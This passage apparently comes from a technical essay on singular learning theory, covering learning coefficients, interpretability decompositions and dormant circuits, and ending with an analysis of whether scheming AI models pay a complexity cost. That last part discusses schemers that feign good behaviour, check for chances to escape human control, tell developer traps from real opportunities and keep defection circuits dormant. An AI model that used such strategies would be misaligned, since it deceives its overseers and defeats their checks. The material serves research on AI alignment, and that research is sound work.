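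In the earlier example, a layer of 100 neurons has activations that span only 90 dimensions, so ten of the neurons are weighted sums of the other 90. One can transfer the outgoing weights of these ten to the other 90 and set the originals to zero without changing the next layer on the training data. The 1,000 free weights then become 1,000 missing connections. For a block of synchronised neurons, a change of coordinates turns the matching block of the weight matrix into the identity, which removes 90 of the 100 connections in a block of ten. In both cases, each free direction beyond the ordinary rescaling of neurons removes at least one connection.

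For real networks, Bushnaq and colleagues propose a more practical change of coordinates called the Interaction Basis. It first drops the directions in a layer's activations that never vary and rescales the rest to vary equally. It then rotates the remaining directions to align with those that most affect the output, and drops any that have no effect. In a linear network, this leaves every variable connected to just one variable in the next layer. For other networks, the derivation assumes that activations and gradients are independent of each other and that layers do not affect each other's curvature.

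Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a version that needs less computation and measures only effects on the next layer. They compared it with principal components, which ignore effects on later layers. To look for modules, they ran a clustering algorithm on the logarithms of the interaction strengths, as the theory suggests.

Some results on toy models were encouraging. In five transformers trained to add modulo 113, the new basis left about 3 irrelevant directions in the middle layer, compared with 14 for principal components. To keep accuracy above 99.9%, it needed fewer connections than principal components across the attention layer in all five models, but it needed fewer across the next layer in only three. After a setting was adjusted, the clustering mostly separated the frequencies in the simplest model, but it did not do so reliably.

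On small image classifiers, the basis gave sparser interactions in every layer of all five models. It also isolated a single direction that separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole network. Setting that direction to its average value for the correct category raised one model's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the network uses it to distinguish animals from vehicles.

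The results on language models were disappointing. In GPT-2 small, removing 80 to 95% of the interactions in either basis raised the loss by less than 0.1, and the new basis did only slightly better. Its first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, and most of the others were hard to interpret. The interactions were sparser in a much smaller model trained on children's stories, but the paper concludes that the method in its current form is not applicable to large language models.

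One possible reason for the failure is that the method allows at most one feature per dimension of a layer, while language models may represent many more. The failure is a problem for this way of removing degeneracy, but it provides little evidence about whether modular networks have lower λ, which the experiments were not designed to test.

### Counting the parts that each input uses

Some of the same researchers then turned from activations to weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors, called parameter components. The components are trained to add up to the original weights, to be as simple as possible, and to represent the network with as few of them as possible on any given input. For example, if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, one component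 should hold that fact, even if the weights involved are spread over several layers, and removing that component should make no difference on inputs that don't require the fact. The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models, with a small error.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled up a successor of this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 non-embedding weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces, each the product of one input direction and one output direction. About 10,000 of these pieces stayed in use, and on average 205 mattered at any one position in the text.

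The test for whether a piece matters resembles the definition of a free direction. The output should stay intact when any combination of the unneeded pieces is removed, in whole or in part, and not only when all of them are removed together. Training searches for the combinations whose removal damages the output most. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both is safe but removing only one is not, so both count as needed. The learning coefficient treats such pairs similarly.

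This count applies to one input at a time, whereas λ covers the whole data distribution. Suppose a network stores 1,000 facts, each in 50 quadratic weights of its own, and each input requires one fact. Every input uses one component, so the count per input is 1. But all 50,000 weights matter on some input, so λ = 25,000. Adding another fact raises λ by 25 and leaves the count per input the same.

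The language model shows the same contrast. A rank-one piece of one of its matrices takes between about 1,500 and 3,800 numbers to specify. The 205 pieces in use at one position contain 1 to 3% as many numbers as the 28 million weights outside the embeddings. Together, the 10,000 pieces still in use contain 15 to 38 million numbers, roughly as many as the weights themselves. So the decomposition finds that each input uses little of the network, but not that the network as a whole has few effective parameters. A network can be modular in the sense that each input uses little of it and still have a high λ.

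It is also unclear how freely the unneeded pieces can vary. Keeping only the needed pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about the original model's loss after 8 to 12% of its training. A 20-step search for harmful combinations produced an average divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions. After 160 steps the average reached 25, which means that the predictions had collapsed. The paper argues that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but for many inputs the unneeded pieces can vary together only within limits.

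### Learning coefficients of single components

One can also measure the complexity of a chosen part directly. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) introduces two restricted versions of the LLC. The weight-refined version varies only the weights of one component, and the data-refined version measures the loss on a chosen set of inputs, such as computer code. In two-layer attention-only transformers, the heads' weight-refined curves start out alike and then diverge during training, with distinctive patterns for different types of head. The data-refined version shows which kinds of data the heads specialise in.

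These restricted values need not add up to the λ of the whole. Two copies whose weights enter as (w₁ + w₂) each have a restricted λ of 1/2, and so does the pair, so the sum is too high. For backups, the sum is too low. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of an output a + b − ab with both weights at 1. If one weight stays at 1, the other can take any value without changing the loss. Each therefore has a restricted λ of 0, and measuring one head at a time would make both look idle. When both weights vary, the loss is (a − 1)²(b − 1)² and λ = 1/2.

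Ji and colleagues made the largest comparison so far of restricted LLCs with circuits identified by other means. They measured all 154 training checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a language model with 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward layers). The task was to predict the correct closing bracket in nested strings of brackets, which the final model does with about 60% accuracy. They first removed and modified components to find a 26-component circuit that performs the task. They then measured how sharply the model's predictions change as each component's weights move away from their trained values. Like the behavioural loss, this measure compares the model with itself.

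They found a serious problem with the usual way of estimating the LLC. With standard settings, the noisy steps moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimates no longer described the trained solution. A pull towards the starting point strong enough to prevent this left the samples almost unaffected by the loss. Ji and colleagues instead accepted only small random changes that nearly preserved the predictions. They also calculated how much of each estimate comes from curvature alone. For a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature μ contributes

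½ · sμ/(1 + sμ),

where s grows with the amount of data and the size of the neighbourhood. When s = 10,000, a direction with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.495, nearly the full 1/2, and one with curvature 0.00001 contributes 0.045.

Between s = 10,000 and s = 1,000,000, the total grew roughly as the 0.6th power of s, because the curvatures ranged continuously from large to tiny with no gap between constrained and free directions. If a component had a fixed number of constrained directions and the rest were free, the total would level off as s increased. In a model like this, a component's complexity depends on the loss scale throughout the range measured. The part of the loss beyond curvature made up only about 0.03% of the typical estimate at s = 10,000, so directions like the w⁴ example had little effect at these scales.

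The estimates agreed moderately well with the circuit analysis, with a rank correlation of 0.64 at the final checkpoint between a component's LLC estimate and the effect of removing it. Perfect agreement would be surprising, because λ reflects the number of constraints on the parameters, while removing a component measures the size of its effect. For example, if the output is sθ plus noise and θ = 1, then λ = 1/2 for any nonzero s, but the effect of setting θ to zero grows with s².

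During training, changes in a component's total curvature between checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing it. Pairing each component's curvature with the median removal effect across the whole model gave 0.50, so most of the agreement reflects a trend that all the components share. The count of constrained directions at large s was more specific to each component, with a correlation of 0.40 with changes in its own removal effect and 0.13 with the median. The correlation with a component's own removal effect was 0.47 outside the circuit but only 0.09 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components become more important by growing stronger along directions that the data already constrain, which leaves the count unchanged.

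They also tested whether complexity costs add up across a redundant group. Removing all eight heads in the first layer does far more damage than the sum of removing each one, so the heads can stand in for each other. The joint LLC estimate for the eight heads was only 5.8% below the sum of their separate estimates. For eight interchangeable copies whose outputs are added together, the gap would approach 88% at large s. This suggests that heads that back each other up can still have mostly separate complexity costs, but the evidence is weak. At small s, the estimate is proportional to total curvature, which adds up exactly even for identical copies, so a small gap could come from the sampling settings as easily as from independence.

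All these results come from one model and one synthetic task. When Ji and colleagues repeated the final-checkpoint comparison on brackets in natural text, where they had not identified a circuit, the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

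## Machinery that training data rarely or never activates

Any single input uses only a small part of a network, and there may be parts that very few or no training inputs use. A circuit is dormant if it affects the output only on inputs that are rare or absent in training. Its complexity cost depends on how often the data activate it. Computer programs are the simplest case because the settings that unused code leaves open are easy to count.

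### Unused code in programs

Some computers run strings of 1,000 bits and stop reading at the end of the program. If a 100-bit program does a job on such a computer, any 900 "garbage bits" can follow it without changing its behaviour, so at least 2^900 of the 2^1000 strings do the job, a fraction of 2^(−100). For a job that takes 110 bits, the same count gives a lower bound of only 2^(−110), which is 1,024 times smaller. A learner that starts with equal belief in every string therefore favours short programs, even though its prior has no explicit term for length. The length of the shortest program for a behaviour is its Kolmogorov complexity. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction over all programs with this preference for short ones.

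Garbage bits are like free parameters, but bits and weights that matter add different amounts of complexity. A bit that must have a particular value adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, regardless of the amount of data. A quadratic weight adds ½ log n, which is 6.9 nats at a million data points, about as much as ten such bits.

Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, connect the two counts using Turing machines with uncertain tables, the setting that Murfet and Troiani later developed. A machine with M states and N symbols has MN entries in its table, one for each pair of state and symbol. Making an entry uncertain takes M + N parameters: N − 1 for the symbol to write, M − 1 for the next state and 2 for the direction. The whole table therefore has MN(M + N) parameters.

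Suppose that a machine using only M′ states and N′ symbols can do the job. As long as the entries it uses are exact, it never looks up the others, so they can hold anything. Watanabe's bound then gives

λ ≤ ½(M + N)M′N′,

which is the theorem that Clift and colleagues prove. With ten states and ten symbols, there are 2,000 parameters and half of that is 1,000. If the job needs only three states and four symbols, λ is at most 120.

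λ can be lower still, because it also depends on how the machine uses each entry. Clift and colleagues tested a machine with two states and three symbols that checks whether a string contains an A. It has 30 parameters, and a machine that uses both states and all three symbols gets a bound of 15 from the theorem. But the perfect settings include a 14-dimensional surface, which lowers the bound to (30 − 14)/2 = 8. Their sampling estimates ranged from 3.2 to 8.1. They describe these as rough, because accurate estimates would need much longer runs.

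Changing an unused entry leaves the loss unchanged only while the used entries are exact. Murfet and Troiani give an example for the same task. On the input A, their machine writes an A, switches to the "accept" state and stays where it is. It looks up the entry for reading a B in that state only if it misreads the writing instruction and writes a B. A second misreading there sends it back to "reject". The squared probability of this double error is w₁²w₂², the same cross-shaped loss as before, so the two parameters interact.

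On the six test inputs, 24 of the machine's 30 parameters each represent a misreading that never changes the answer by itself. The bound for error correction implies that those 24 add at most 24/4 = 6 to λ. The other six add at most 1/2 each, so λ is at most 9.

Whether part of a program counts as unused also depends on the computer that runs the program. Murfet and Troiani point out that one could build a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the result instead of running it. The structure of that part would then have no effect on λ.

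### Carrying the argument over to neural networks

*Proof idea*, an online post, proposes a way to prove that Bayesian learning on some neural networks approximates Solomonoff induction, restricted to programs of limited length, run time and memory. The networks have to feed their outputs back in as inputs, as a transformer does when it writes out its reasoning step by step. Some layers would simulate a universal computer and others would store a program for it. A shorter program would leave more of the storage unused, so more weights could vary without changing the network's output, and the program would occupy more volume in weight space.

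*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes that researchers have proved such transformers can run any program, even when each weight has a fixed number of bits. The argument also requires that unused storage add no complexity.

That is harder to arrange in a network than in a computer. A computer never reads its garbage bits, but a network uses all its weights in every pass. An unused storage weight is therefore harmless only if something keeps its contribution at zero, and the weights that do this may themselves need fixed values. If they are gate weights, each can add up to 1/2 to λ. The construction discussed under the post instead gives unneeded storage neurons large negative biases, which makes them dead units. Their other weights can then vary freely unless they become large enough to overcome the bias.

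This construction stores programs inefficiently, using 9/2 + 5d/2 parameters for each bit of program, where d is the width of the transformer's residual stream. With d = 1,000 and 16-bit parameters, that is about 2,500 parameters, or 40,000 bits. The author thinks a better design could need far fewer parameters, but has not proved it.

This bounds the learner's total prediction error by f log 2 for each parameter that the simulator or the program needs, where f is the number of bits per parameter. The author expects that ½ log n would replace f log 2 if the weights were real numbers. For 16-bit weights, the two are equal at n = 2^32, about four billion data points. Beyond that, the weights are too coarse for the complexity cost to keep growing as the theory for real numbers predicts.

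In a reply to *Proof idea*, Murfet objects that describing a network's weights as program code does not by itself connect λ to Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov complexity usually enters through the choice of prior. In a model with continuous parameters, the prior contributes a constant to the free energy, while λ multiplies log n. He thinks the connection has to come from unused code being degenerate, as in the theorem for Turing machines, and that it gives only an upper bound on λ, which could be lower, for example in programs that correct their own errors. The author agreed that describing λ as roughly Kolmogorov complexity was misleading.

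So the claim for transformers is still a conjecture, supported by proof sketches for most of its steps. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) addresses the same gap by looking for description-length objectives that would select transformers that compress their data well. For networks without loops, the post suggests that λ relates to circuit size rather than program length. Such a network cannot reuse the same weights for later steps, so it needs separate weights each time a step repeats.

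### Effects too small to see at a coarse loss scale

Even a weight that does affect the loss can look free if its effect is small. In the earlier example from Bushnaq and colleagues, the loss c²w² + w⁴, λ(ε) rises from 1/4 to 1/2 as ε falls below about c⁴. An exact solution shows that the change is gradual. The loss is at most ε when w² is at most (√(c⁴ + 4ε) − c²)/2, and taking the slope of log V(ε) against log ε gives

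λ(ε) = ¼ · (1 + c²/√(c⁴ + 4ε)).

The halfway point is at ε = ¾c⁴. With c = 0.1, λ(ε) is 0.26 at ε = 0.01 and 0.495 at ε = 0.000001.

The quadratic term adds to the free energy only after the crossover. Without it, the volume would be 2ε^(1/4). With it, the volume at small ε is 2√ε/c. The ratio of the two, with ε = 1/n, gives an extra cost of

¼ log(nc⁴)

once n is well above 1/c⁴, and almost nothing while n is well below it. For c = 0.1 that is 1.2 nats at a million data points and 4.6 at a trillion.

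### Circuits that few inputs use

Rare use delays the cost of a whole circuit in the same way. Suppose that a circuit with weights w₂ affects the output only on a fraction p of inputs, and that it is independent of the rest of the network. Let K₂ be its excess loss averaged over just those inputs. Then

K = K₁(w₁) + p · K₂(w₂).

A Bayesian learner with n data points multiplies the weight of each setting of w₂ by e^(−npK₂). This is exactly what it would do with np data points that all used the circuit. By the free energy formula, the circuit's complexity cost is therefore about

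λ₂ log(np)

when np is well above 1, and close to zero when np is well below 1. For a single weight that can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, with K₂ = w₂², the exact cost is 0.003 nats at np = 0.01, 0.29 at np = 1 and 2.4 at np = 100, where the formula gives 2.3.

In the limit of infinite data, the circuit adds its full λ₂ to λ, however small p is. Rare activation reduces the complexity penalty by λ₂ log(1/p), an amount that does not grow with the data.

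If using the circuit lowers the loss by s each time, the total saving is nps. A Bayesian learner favours having the circuit when this saving exceeds the complexity cost, which happens when s is greater than λ₂ log(np)/(np). For example, if λ₂ = 500, which corresponds to 1,000 quadratic weights, and p = 10⁻⁶, then s must exceed about 3.5 nats when n = 10⁹, but only about 0.007 nats when n = 10¹².

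| Data points n | Times used | Cost of the circuit (nats) | Saving per use that pays for it (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 1,000 | 3,454 | 3.5 |
| 10¹² | 1,000,000 | 6,908 | 0.007 |

With a billion data points, the circuit offsets its complexity only if it makes the correct answer about 32 times more probable each time it is used. With a trillion, making the answer 0.7% more probable is enough. If the circuit reduces the loss by 1 nat per use, it offsets its complexity after roughly 4,200 uses, which takes 4.2 billion data points. These figures leave out constant terms.

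The formula covers the circuit's contents but not the mechanism that keeps it inactive on other inputs. Murfet and Troiani analyse a Turing machine that first sorts its inputs into two kinds, then runs a separate part of its transition table for each. To second order, no term in the loss links the two parts, which matches the split into K₁ and pK₂. The entries that sort the inputs can interact with both parts, because a sorting error can make the output wrong for either kind of input.

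Likewise, a network with a dormant circuit may need a trigger with precise weights to distinguish rare inputs from common ones, and each of those weights adds the full ½ log n to the complexity. Ten of them would add 138 nats at a trillion data points, which is small compared with 6,908. But if the circuit is so rarely active that np is below 1, its contents add almost nothing, and most of the added complexity comes from the trigger. The trigger adds nothing if it has a wide margin, for example if it is a ReLU unit whose weighted sum is far below zero on all the common inputs.

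### Circuits that no input uses

If no training input activates the circuit, p is zero, so by the free rule λ is the same with or without it. As with a circuit behind a closed gate, the only remaining complexity cost is a constant for having weights that contain that particular circuit.

A circuit of 100 weights that must each lie in a particular tenth of their range fills a fraction 10^(−100) of the free volume. If the data never use the circuit, its complexity cost is therefore 230 nats at every n. If a fraction p of the n training examples use it, the data eventually confine its weights more tightly. Suppose that each weight has a range of 1 and that an error of w in it adds w² to the loss per use. After np uses, the data confine each weight to a width of about 1/√(np), which is narrower than a tenth once np exceeds 100. From then on, the complexity cost is 50 log(np) nats.

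| Data points n | Never used | Used on one input in a million | Used on every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 230 | 230 | 691 |
| 10⁹ | 230 | 345 | 1,036 |
| 10¹² | 230 | 691 | 1,382 |

The circuit that is never used has the smallest complexity penalty, but that does not make it likely. Its probability is 10^(−100) before the learner sees any data and still 10^(−100) after a trillion examples. If a circuit instead lowers the loss on the inputs that use it, the total reduction in loss grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, so enough data will make the circuit almost certain.

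An unused behaviour is more likely to appear if many different circuits can produce it. If 10^60 separate arrangements of the weights produce it, each with probability 10^(−100), the total probability is 10^(−40). The probability therefore depends on the share of the free volume that produces the behaviour in any form.

Constant terms like these can outweigh the λ log n term at realistic amounts of data, because log n is only 27.6 at a trillion data points. At that point, a difference of 300 in λ contributes about 8,300 nats, less than a constant difference of 10,000 nats. Murfet and Troiani expect that lower-order terms may matter a good deal when the learner chooses between programs, and they describe λ as a starting point for the theory.

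### When the inputs can come from anywhere

All these costs are calculated for inputs from the training distribution. A circuit that is idle on those inputs may become active on others, and λ gives no information about what it will do then. *Proof idea* aims at a guarantee for programs that requires no assumption about the input distribution. The same argument works for real-valued weights.

Suppose a Bayesian learner sees inputs from any source, in any order, and predicts each label before updating on the correct one. Its total error is the sum of the negative log probabilities it gave to the correct labels. Its prior is uniform over a region of parameter space with volume V₀. For any reference network in that region, let V_all(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose log probabilities differ from the reference network's by at most ε for every label on every possible input.

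The probability that the learner gives to the whole sequence of n labels is the average, over the prior, of the probabilities that the individual settings give. Each setting counted in V_all(ε) gives the sequence at least e^(−nε) times the probability that the reference network gives it. Those settings make up a fraction V_all(ε)/V₀ of the prior. Taking minus the logarithm,

learner's total error ≤ reference network's total error + nε + log(V₀/V_all(ε)).

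This holds for any n, ε and reference network. A network with a low error and a large V_all(ε) gives the tightest bound.

This volume is smaller than the one that defines λ, because the settings have to match the reference network on every possible input instead of on average over the training data. A circuit that is idle in training but active on other possible inputs therefore adds to the complexity. Each weight is also constrained more tightly, because a small change in a weight changes the log probabilities in proportion to its size but raises the average excess loss in proportion to its square. With ε near 1/n, a weight that affects the output on some possible input adds about log n to the complexity instead of ½ log n.

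For example, suppose a network's training loss depends quadratically on 1,000 weights, and another 100 weights matter only on inputs that never occur in training. The network's λ is 500. The bound counts all 1,100 weights at about log n nats each, which is roughly 22,800 nats at a billion data points, or 0.00002 nats per prediction.

"Every possible input" must refer to a limited set. If inputs can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny change in a weight can change some log probability by more than ε, so V_all(ε) is typically zero and the bound is vacuous. Even a ReLU unit that is dead on all ordinary inputs will usually fire on some extreme one.

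The bound also allows dormant circuits to behave badly when they first become active. It limits only the total error, and 22,800 nats is enough for more than 4,000 confident mistakes at 5 nats each. Training data that never activated a circuit carry no information about its weights, so the learner's posterior over those weights still matches the prior when the first inputs that use them arrive. The learner then corrects its errors using the labels. A deployed network with fixed weights does not update, so the bound does not apply to it.

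## Does the extra reasoning needed for scheming carry a complexity cost?

A scheming model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other goals later, which requires some reasoning that its training tasks don't. Whether a learning process that favors low λ is biased against schemers for this reason depends on whether the extra reasoning raises λ.

### The argument and its premises

In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the extra reasoning a schemer might do. It has to work out that doing well in training serves its longer-term goal. It also has to check, often and accurately enough, whether it has a real chance to escape human control, even though people may be setting traps for it. Some schemers might also sabotage their work under supervision and then have to hide it, but this is optional because a schemer can act exactly like a model that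 wants high reward until an opportunity arises.

Carlsmith mostly considers the time this extra reasoning takes. In his rough calculation, ten steps out of 10,000 use 0.1% of the model's computation. But he adds that the weights may have to encode the reasoning, which would give it a complexity cost too. In an online comment on Carlsmith's report, Quintin Pope argues more firmly that every extra computation narrows the range of weight settings that will work, because the network has to contain circuits that perform it. He concludes that schemers take up less volume in weight space than networks that do the task directly.

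In the terms of singular learning theory, the argument has four premises:

1. A schemer does situational reasoning, meaning reasoning about whether it is in training or a test and what to do in view of that. Other models do not.
2. The circuits for this reasoning constrain weights that would otherwise be free.
3. Constraining more weights raises λ.
4. Among networks with the same loss, training favours those with lower λ.

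Training therefore disfavours schemers, and the effect could be large. If situational reasoning took 1,000 weights that each affect the loss quadratically, and changed nothing else, the learning coefficient λ would rise by 500, and the complexity penalty at a trillion data points would be about 13,800 nats.

A Bayesian learner with enough data provably favors low λ. Constraining more weights raises λ, as long as those weights affect the loss quadratically and independently. Most of the dispute is about whether scheming requires extra reasoning and, if so, whether that reasoning constrains any additional weights.

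### Adding a step or replacing one

Pope's comment replies to the "counting argument" for scheming, which holds that most networks that do well in training are schemers, because many goals would give a model a reason to scheme and only a few would make it behave well for its own sake. Pope parodies this argument by imagining an image generator that draws a llama in its early layers, deletes it, and then draws the picture the user asked for. There are many possible llamas and only one way to draw none, so the same reasoning implies that most image generators contain llamas, which nobody expects.

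The parody works because networks whose early layers do nothing in particular greatly outnumber those whose early layers draw a llama. If networks that draw one particular llama take up a fraction 10^(−1000) of the free volume, like the 1,000-weight circuit behind a closed gate described earlier, then networks that draw any of 10^100 different llamas take up only 10^(−900) of it.

Scheming differs somewhat from this, because nothing deletes the schemer's reasoning. Pope describes a schemer as a network that has an internal goal, infers from that goal that it should do well in training, works out how, and then does it. An honest network needs only the last two steps, so the schemer must be more constrained.

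Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has long argued that scheming is a serious possibility, thinks this is a wrong description of the model that doesn't scheme. A network that simply tries to do well in training needs some stored specification of what doing well means. A schemer can work that out from its goal and its knowledge of the world, so its reasoning might replace the specification rather than add to it. Hubinger also expects an aligned model to reason somewhat about training, since training is part of the world it has to understand.

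If the parts are independent, the schemer's λ minus the direct network's λ equals the λ of the schemer's goal and reasoning minus the λ of the direct network's stored specification. Suppose the goal and reasoning take 1,000 quadratic weights. If the specification takes 500, the schemer's λ is higher by 250, which makes its λ log n term 6,900 nats larger at a trillion data points. If the specification takes 3,000, the schemer's λ is lower by 1,000, and the term is 27,600 nats smaller. Nobody has measured either quantity in a real model, so the premise that schemers need more machinery than direct networks is a guess.

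Pope anticipates Hubinger's reply and answers that having a motive does not reduce complexity, because the circuits that figure things out add complexity themselves. This is right if complexity is measured by λ, but it would be wrong if complexity were measured by the length of a computer program, since a short program can run for a long time. How much the reasoning adds to λ, however, depends on how the network reasons. Within a single pass through the network, a step that repeats ten times needs ten sets of weights. If one set has 100 quadratic weights and the sets are independent, the ten together add 500 to λ. A language model that writes out its reasoning uses the same weights for every word, so the ten steps can share one set, which adds 50. Long reasoning therefore adds much less to λ in models that reason in writing than Pope's picture of a single pass suggests.

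The aligned network could also be the more complex one. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) compares a simple, misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one that has a lower loss. A Bayesian learner prefers the misaligned solution until it has enough data. For instance, if the aligned solution's λ is higher by 1,000 and its loss is lower by a millionth of a nat, the learner switches at about 24 billion data points. If the misaligned solution is a schemer that does equally well in training, more data doesn't cause this switch.

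### Reasoning that never runs in training

If no training input activates a network's circuits for planning an escape, those circuits add nothing to λ, and the data doesn't select for them.

Some of a schemer's reasoning has to run during training, because that reasoning is why it behaves well there. A network that behaves well for other reasons, while its circuits for defection stay dormant, is more like a model with a hidden backdoor. The only parts of a schemer that can stay dormant throughout training are those it uses after deciding to defect, such as its plans for what to do once it has escaped. Many of those parts would probably draw on general abilities that the model needs anyway.

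A schemer could also reason at first and later stop. Carlsmith suggests that a model might store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out each time. He notes, however, that the stored conclusion takes up parameters of its own, much as a goal does, and that training might then keep the conclusion and discard the goal that led to it.

Once the conclusion is stored, the network no longer uses the original reasoning, so the weights behind that reasoning become free and stop adding to λ. The stored conclusion then plays the same role as an honest network's direct disposition to behave well, and there is no obvious reason for it to need more weights. A former schemer of this kind therefore has about the same λ as an honest network, so the learning process favors neither by much. Carlsmith points out that the check for a chance to defect is harder to store, because the answer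 can change between situations.

### Reasoning that always concludes "comply"

Suppose that a model computes a score from each input, defects if the score is above zero, and otherwise does what an honest model would do. The circuit that computes the score runs on every input, but on every training input the score is well below zero. If this margin is wide enough, small changes to the circuit's weights never bring the score above zero on those inputs, so they never change those outputs. The circuit therefore adds nothing to λ, for the same reason a dead unit adds nothing.

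The obvious reply is that reasoning can go wrong. A model that considers defecting on every input will sometimes defect when it should not, and keeping it reliable takes some precision. We can work out how much in a simple case. Let the score be

s = −1 + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d,

where the z's are features of the input that vary independently, each with a normal distribution and an average square of 1. If all the w's are zero, the score is always −1. Larger weights make it vary between inputs, and occasionally it crosses zero.

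Suppose each mistaken defection adds 10 nats to the loss. A learner with n data points can tolerate about 1 nat in total, or one mistake in 10n inputs. The size of the weights, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares, equals the standard deviation of the score. With a million data points, this size can be at most about 0.19. With a trillion, the limit falls only to about 0.14, because the tail of a normal distribution falls off extremely fast.

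The room for each weight therefore shrinks only to 0.71 times its earlier size as the data grow a millionfold. This adds 0.35 nats per weight, compared with 6.9 nats for a quadratic weight, or about 350 nats compared with 6,900 for 1,000 weights. In general, the complexity cost of reliability grows like (d/2) log log n, so it contributes nothing to λ. Keeping a well-separated decision reliable does have a complexity cost, but it is about a twentieth of what the extra-machinery argument assumes, and the fraction gets smaller as the data grow.

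The calculation assumes that training inputs look nothing like real opportunities to defect. Carlsmith expects developers to make this false by setting traps, which are fake opportunities that let them watch what models do. A schemer that wants to seize real opportunities and ignore traps needs a score that comes out just below zero on very convincing traps. The weights that recognise traps then affect the model's behaviour on the training data, and each trap constrains them further.

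If one input in a million is a trap and recognising traps takes 1,000 quadratic weights, this recognition adds several thousand nats of complexity, as much as the rarely used circuit in the earlier table. A more cautious schemer can avoid most of this complexity by waiting for unmistakable evidence. Carlsmith mentions Paul Christiano's example of a model that waits until it sees the factors of a 2,048-bit number that nobody can currently factor. No trap can imitate that, so the check has a huge margin.

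Caution has a drawback for the schemer, as Carlsmith also notes. While it waits, people have more time to solve the alignment problem, and the schemer may even help them by doing its assigned work well. But this drawback is not part of the training loss, so a Bayesian learner does not take it into account. Traps give the learner much more reason to prefer patient schemers to eager ones than to prefer honest models to patient schemers.

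Sabotage during training changes the model's outputs and lowers its reward, so training penalises it through the loss regardless of its effect on λ.

### Reasoning shared with useful abilities

A capable model already has to plan, keep track of what people know and want, and understand how AI systems are built and tested, because people ask it about all of these things. If a schemer uses the same circuits to reason about its own situation, the sum rule does not apply, because the two uses share weights. The training tasks already require those weights to keep their values, so reusing them adds only the complexity of the extra connection.

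If the connection has C weights, they can add at most C/2 to λ, by the same comparison that limits the complexity cost of weights between modules. A connection that reads 4,096 coordinates and writes to 4,096 others has 8,192 weights, so it can add at most 4,096 to λ, or about 113,000 nats at a trillion data points.

The weights that connect a schemer's planning circuits to its decisions about its own conduct may add nothing to the difference in λ between the schemer and an honest network, because an honest network with the same architecture has those weights too. If the honest network doesn't connect the two, the data must hold those weights at zero, which usually adds just as much to λ, as in the earlier two-module network.

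The schemer could still have higher complexity for two reasons. If the honest network never activates the planning circuits on ordinary tasks, the weights that read from those circuits are free to vary, but they are constrained in a schemer that plans on every task. The schemer's decision might also depend on a value inside the planning circuits that could otherwise vary, which would constrain those circuits further. This adds little complexity if the decision depends only on a clear-cut final answer.

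Critics can reply that reusing the model's planning ability also has to be specified, because something has to direct the planning at the model's own training and turn the result into behaviour. This is a fair point, but most of it concerns the constant penalty for a particular arrangement, which was 230 nats in the earlier example with 100 weights. That penalty is large, though much smaller than the 13,800 nats in the original argument, and the number of different arrangements that would also produce scheming offsets part of it.

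Pope also questions where the connection would come from. He accepts that networks will learn flexible planning, but expects them to learn it from examples in the training data and to use it as those examples do. He does not expect a network's inductive biases to produce hidden planning and direct it at purposes foreign to the data. As evidence he cites the "reversal curse", the finding that language models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. If a model can't make that inference, he argues, it is unlikely to get from "I have goal x" to a detailed account of what its training rewards.

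Carlsmith replied that he did not see the reversal curse as strong evidence. In his view, the question is whether training is compatible with a model using its planning ability for some other goal that also leads it to do well. Singular learning theory does not settle this, because the schemer and the honest model have the same loss and, if they share abilities, may have nearly the same λ. The choice between them would then depend on constant terms.

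The reversal curse is also stronger evidence about the limits of reasoning in a single pass than about those of written reasoning. Pope expected later training methods to overcome the curse, and his point was about the ratio between a network's hidden reasoning and its visible abilities. A model that reasons in writing can make inferences that would be difficult in one pass, but anyone who reads the scratchpad can then look for signs of scheming.

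### Which measure of complexity applies to neural networks

Participants in this debate often mean different things by "simple". Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings. "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the code needed to write the network's algorithm in a programming language. "Parameter simplicity" is, roughly, the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. He prefers parameter simplicity because it refers to a resource that training has to manage, but he leaves open how to measure it.

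In an analysis of scheming that Carlsmith discusses, Hubinger measures complexity by code length. He adds up the complexity of a model's knowledge of the world, its procedure for pursuing goals and the goals themselves. He assumes that only the goals differ between schemers and other models, so any extra machinery for scheming adds no complexity. Carlsmith doubts this assumption because reasoning about reward and about when to defect could need extra parameters. He thinks schemers probably can have simpler goals, but guesses that this reduces complexity very little, perhaps by 50 parameters in a model with a trillion.

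The learning coefficient λ is a natural way to make parameter simplicity precise, because 2λ counts the weights that the data constrain. The informal idea doesn't distinguish these from all the weights a circuit occupies. A check that always comes out the same way may occupy thousands of weights, none of which the data constrain. Carlsmith is right to suspect that schemers' reasoning takes extra parameters if we count the weights it occupies, but this does not mean that it has a higher λ.

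The debate came to centre on the choice of measure after Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticised the counting argument by comparing it with one for overfitting. There are far more ways to fit the training data and get everything else wrong than ways to generalise, so the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will memorise their data and fail on anything new, which they generally don't.

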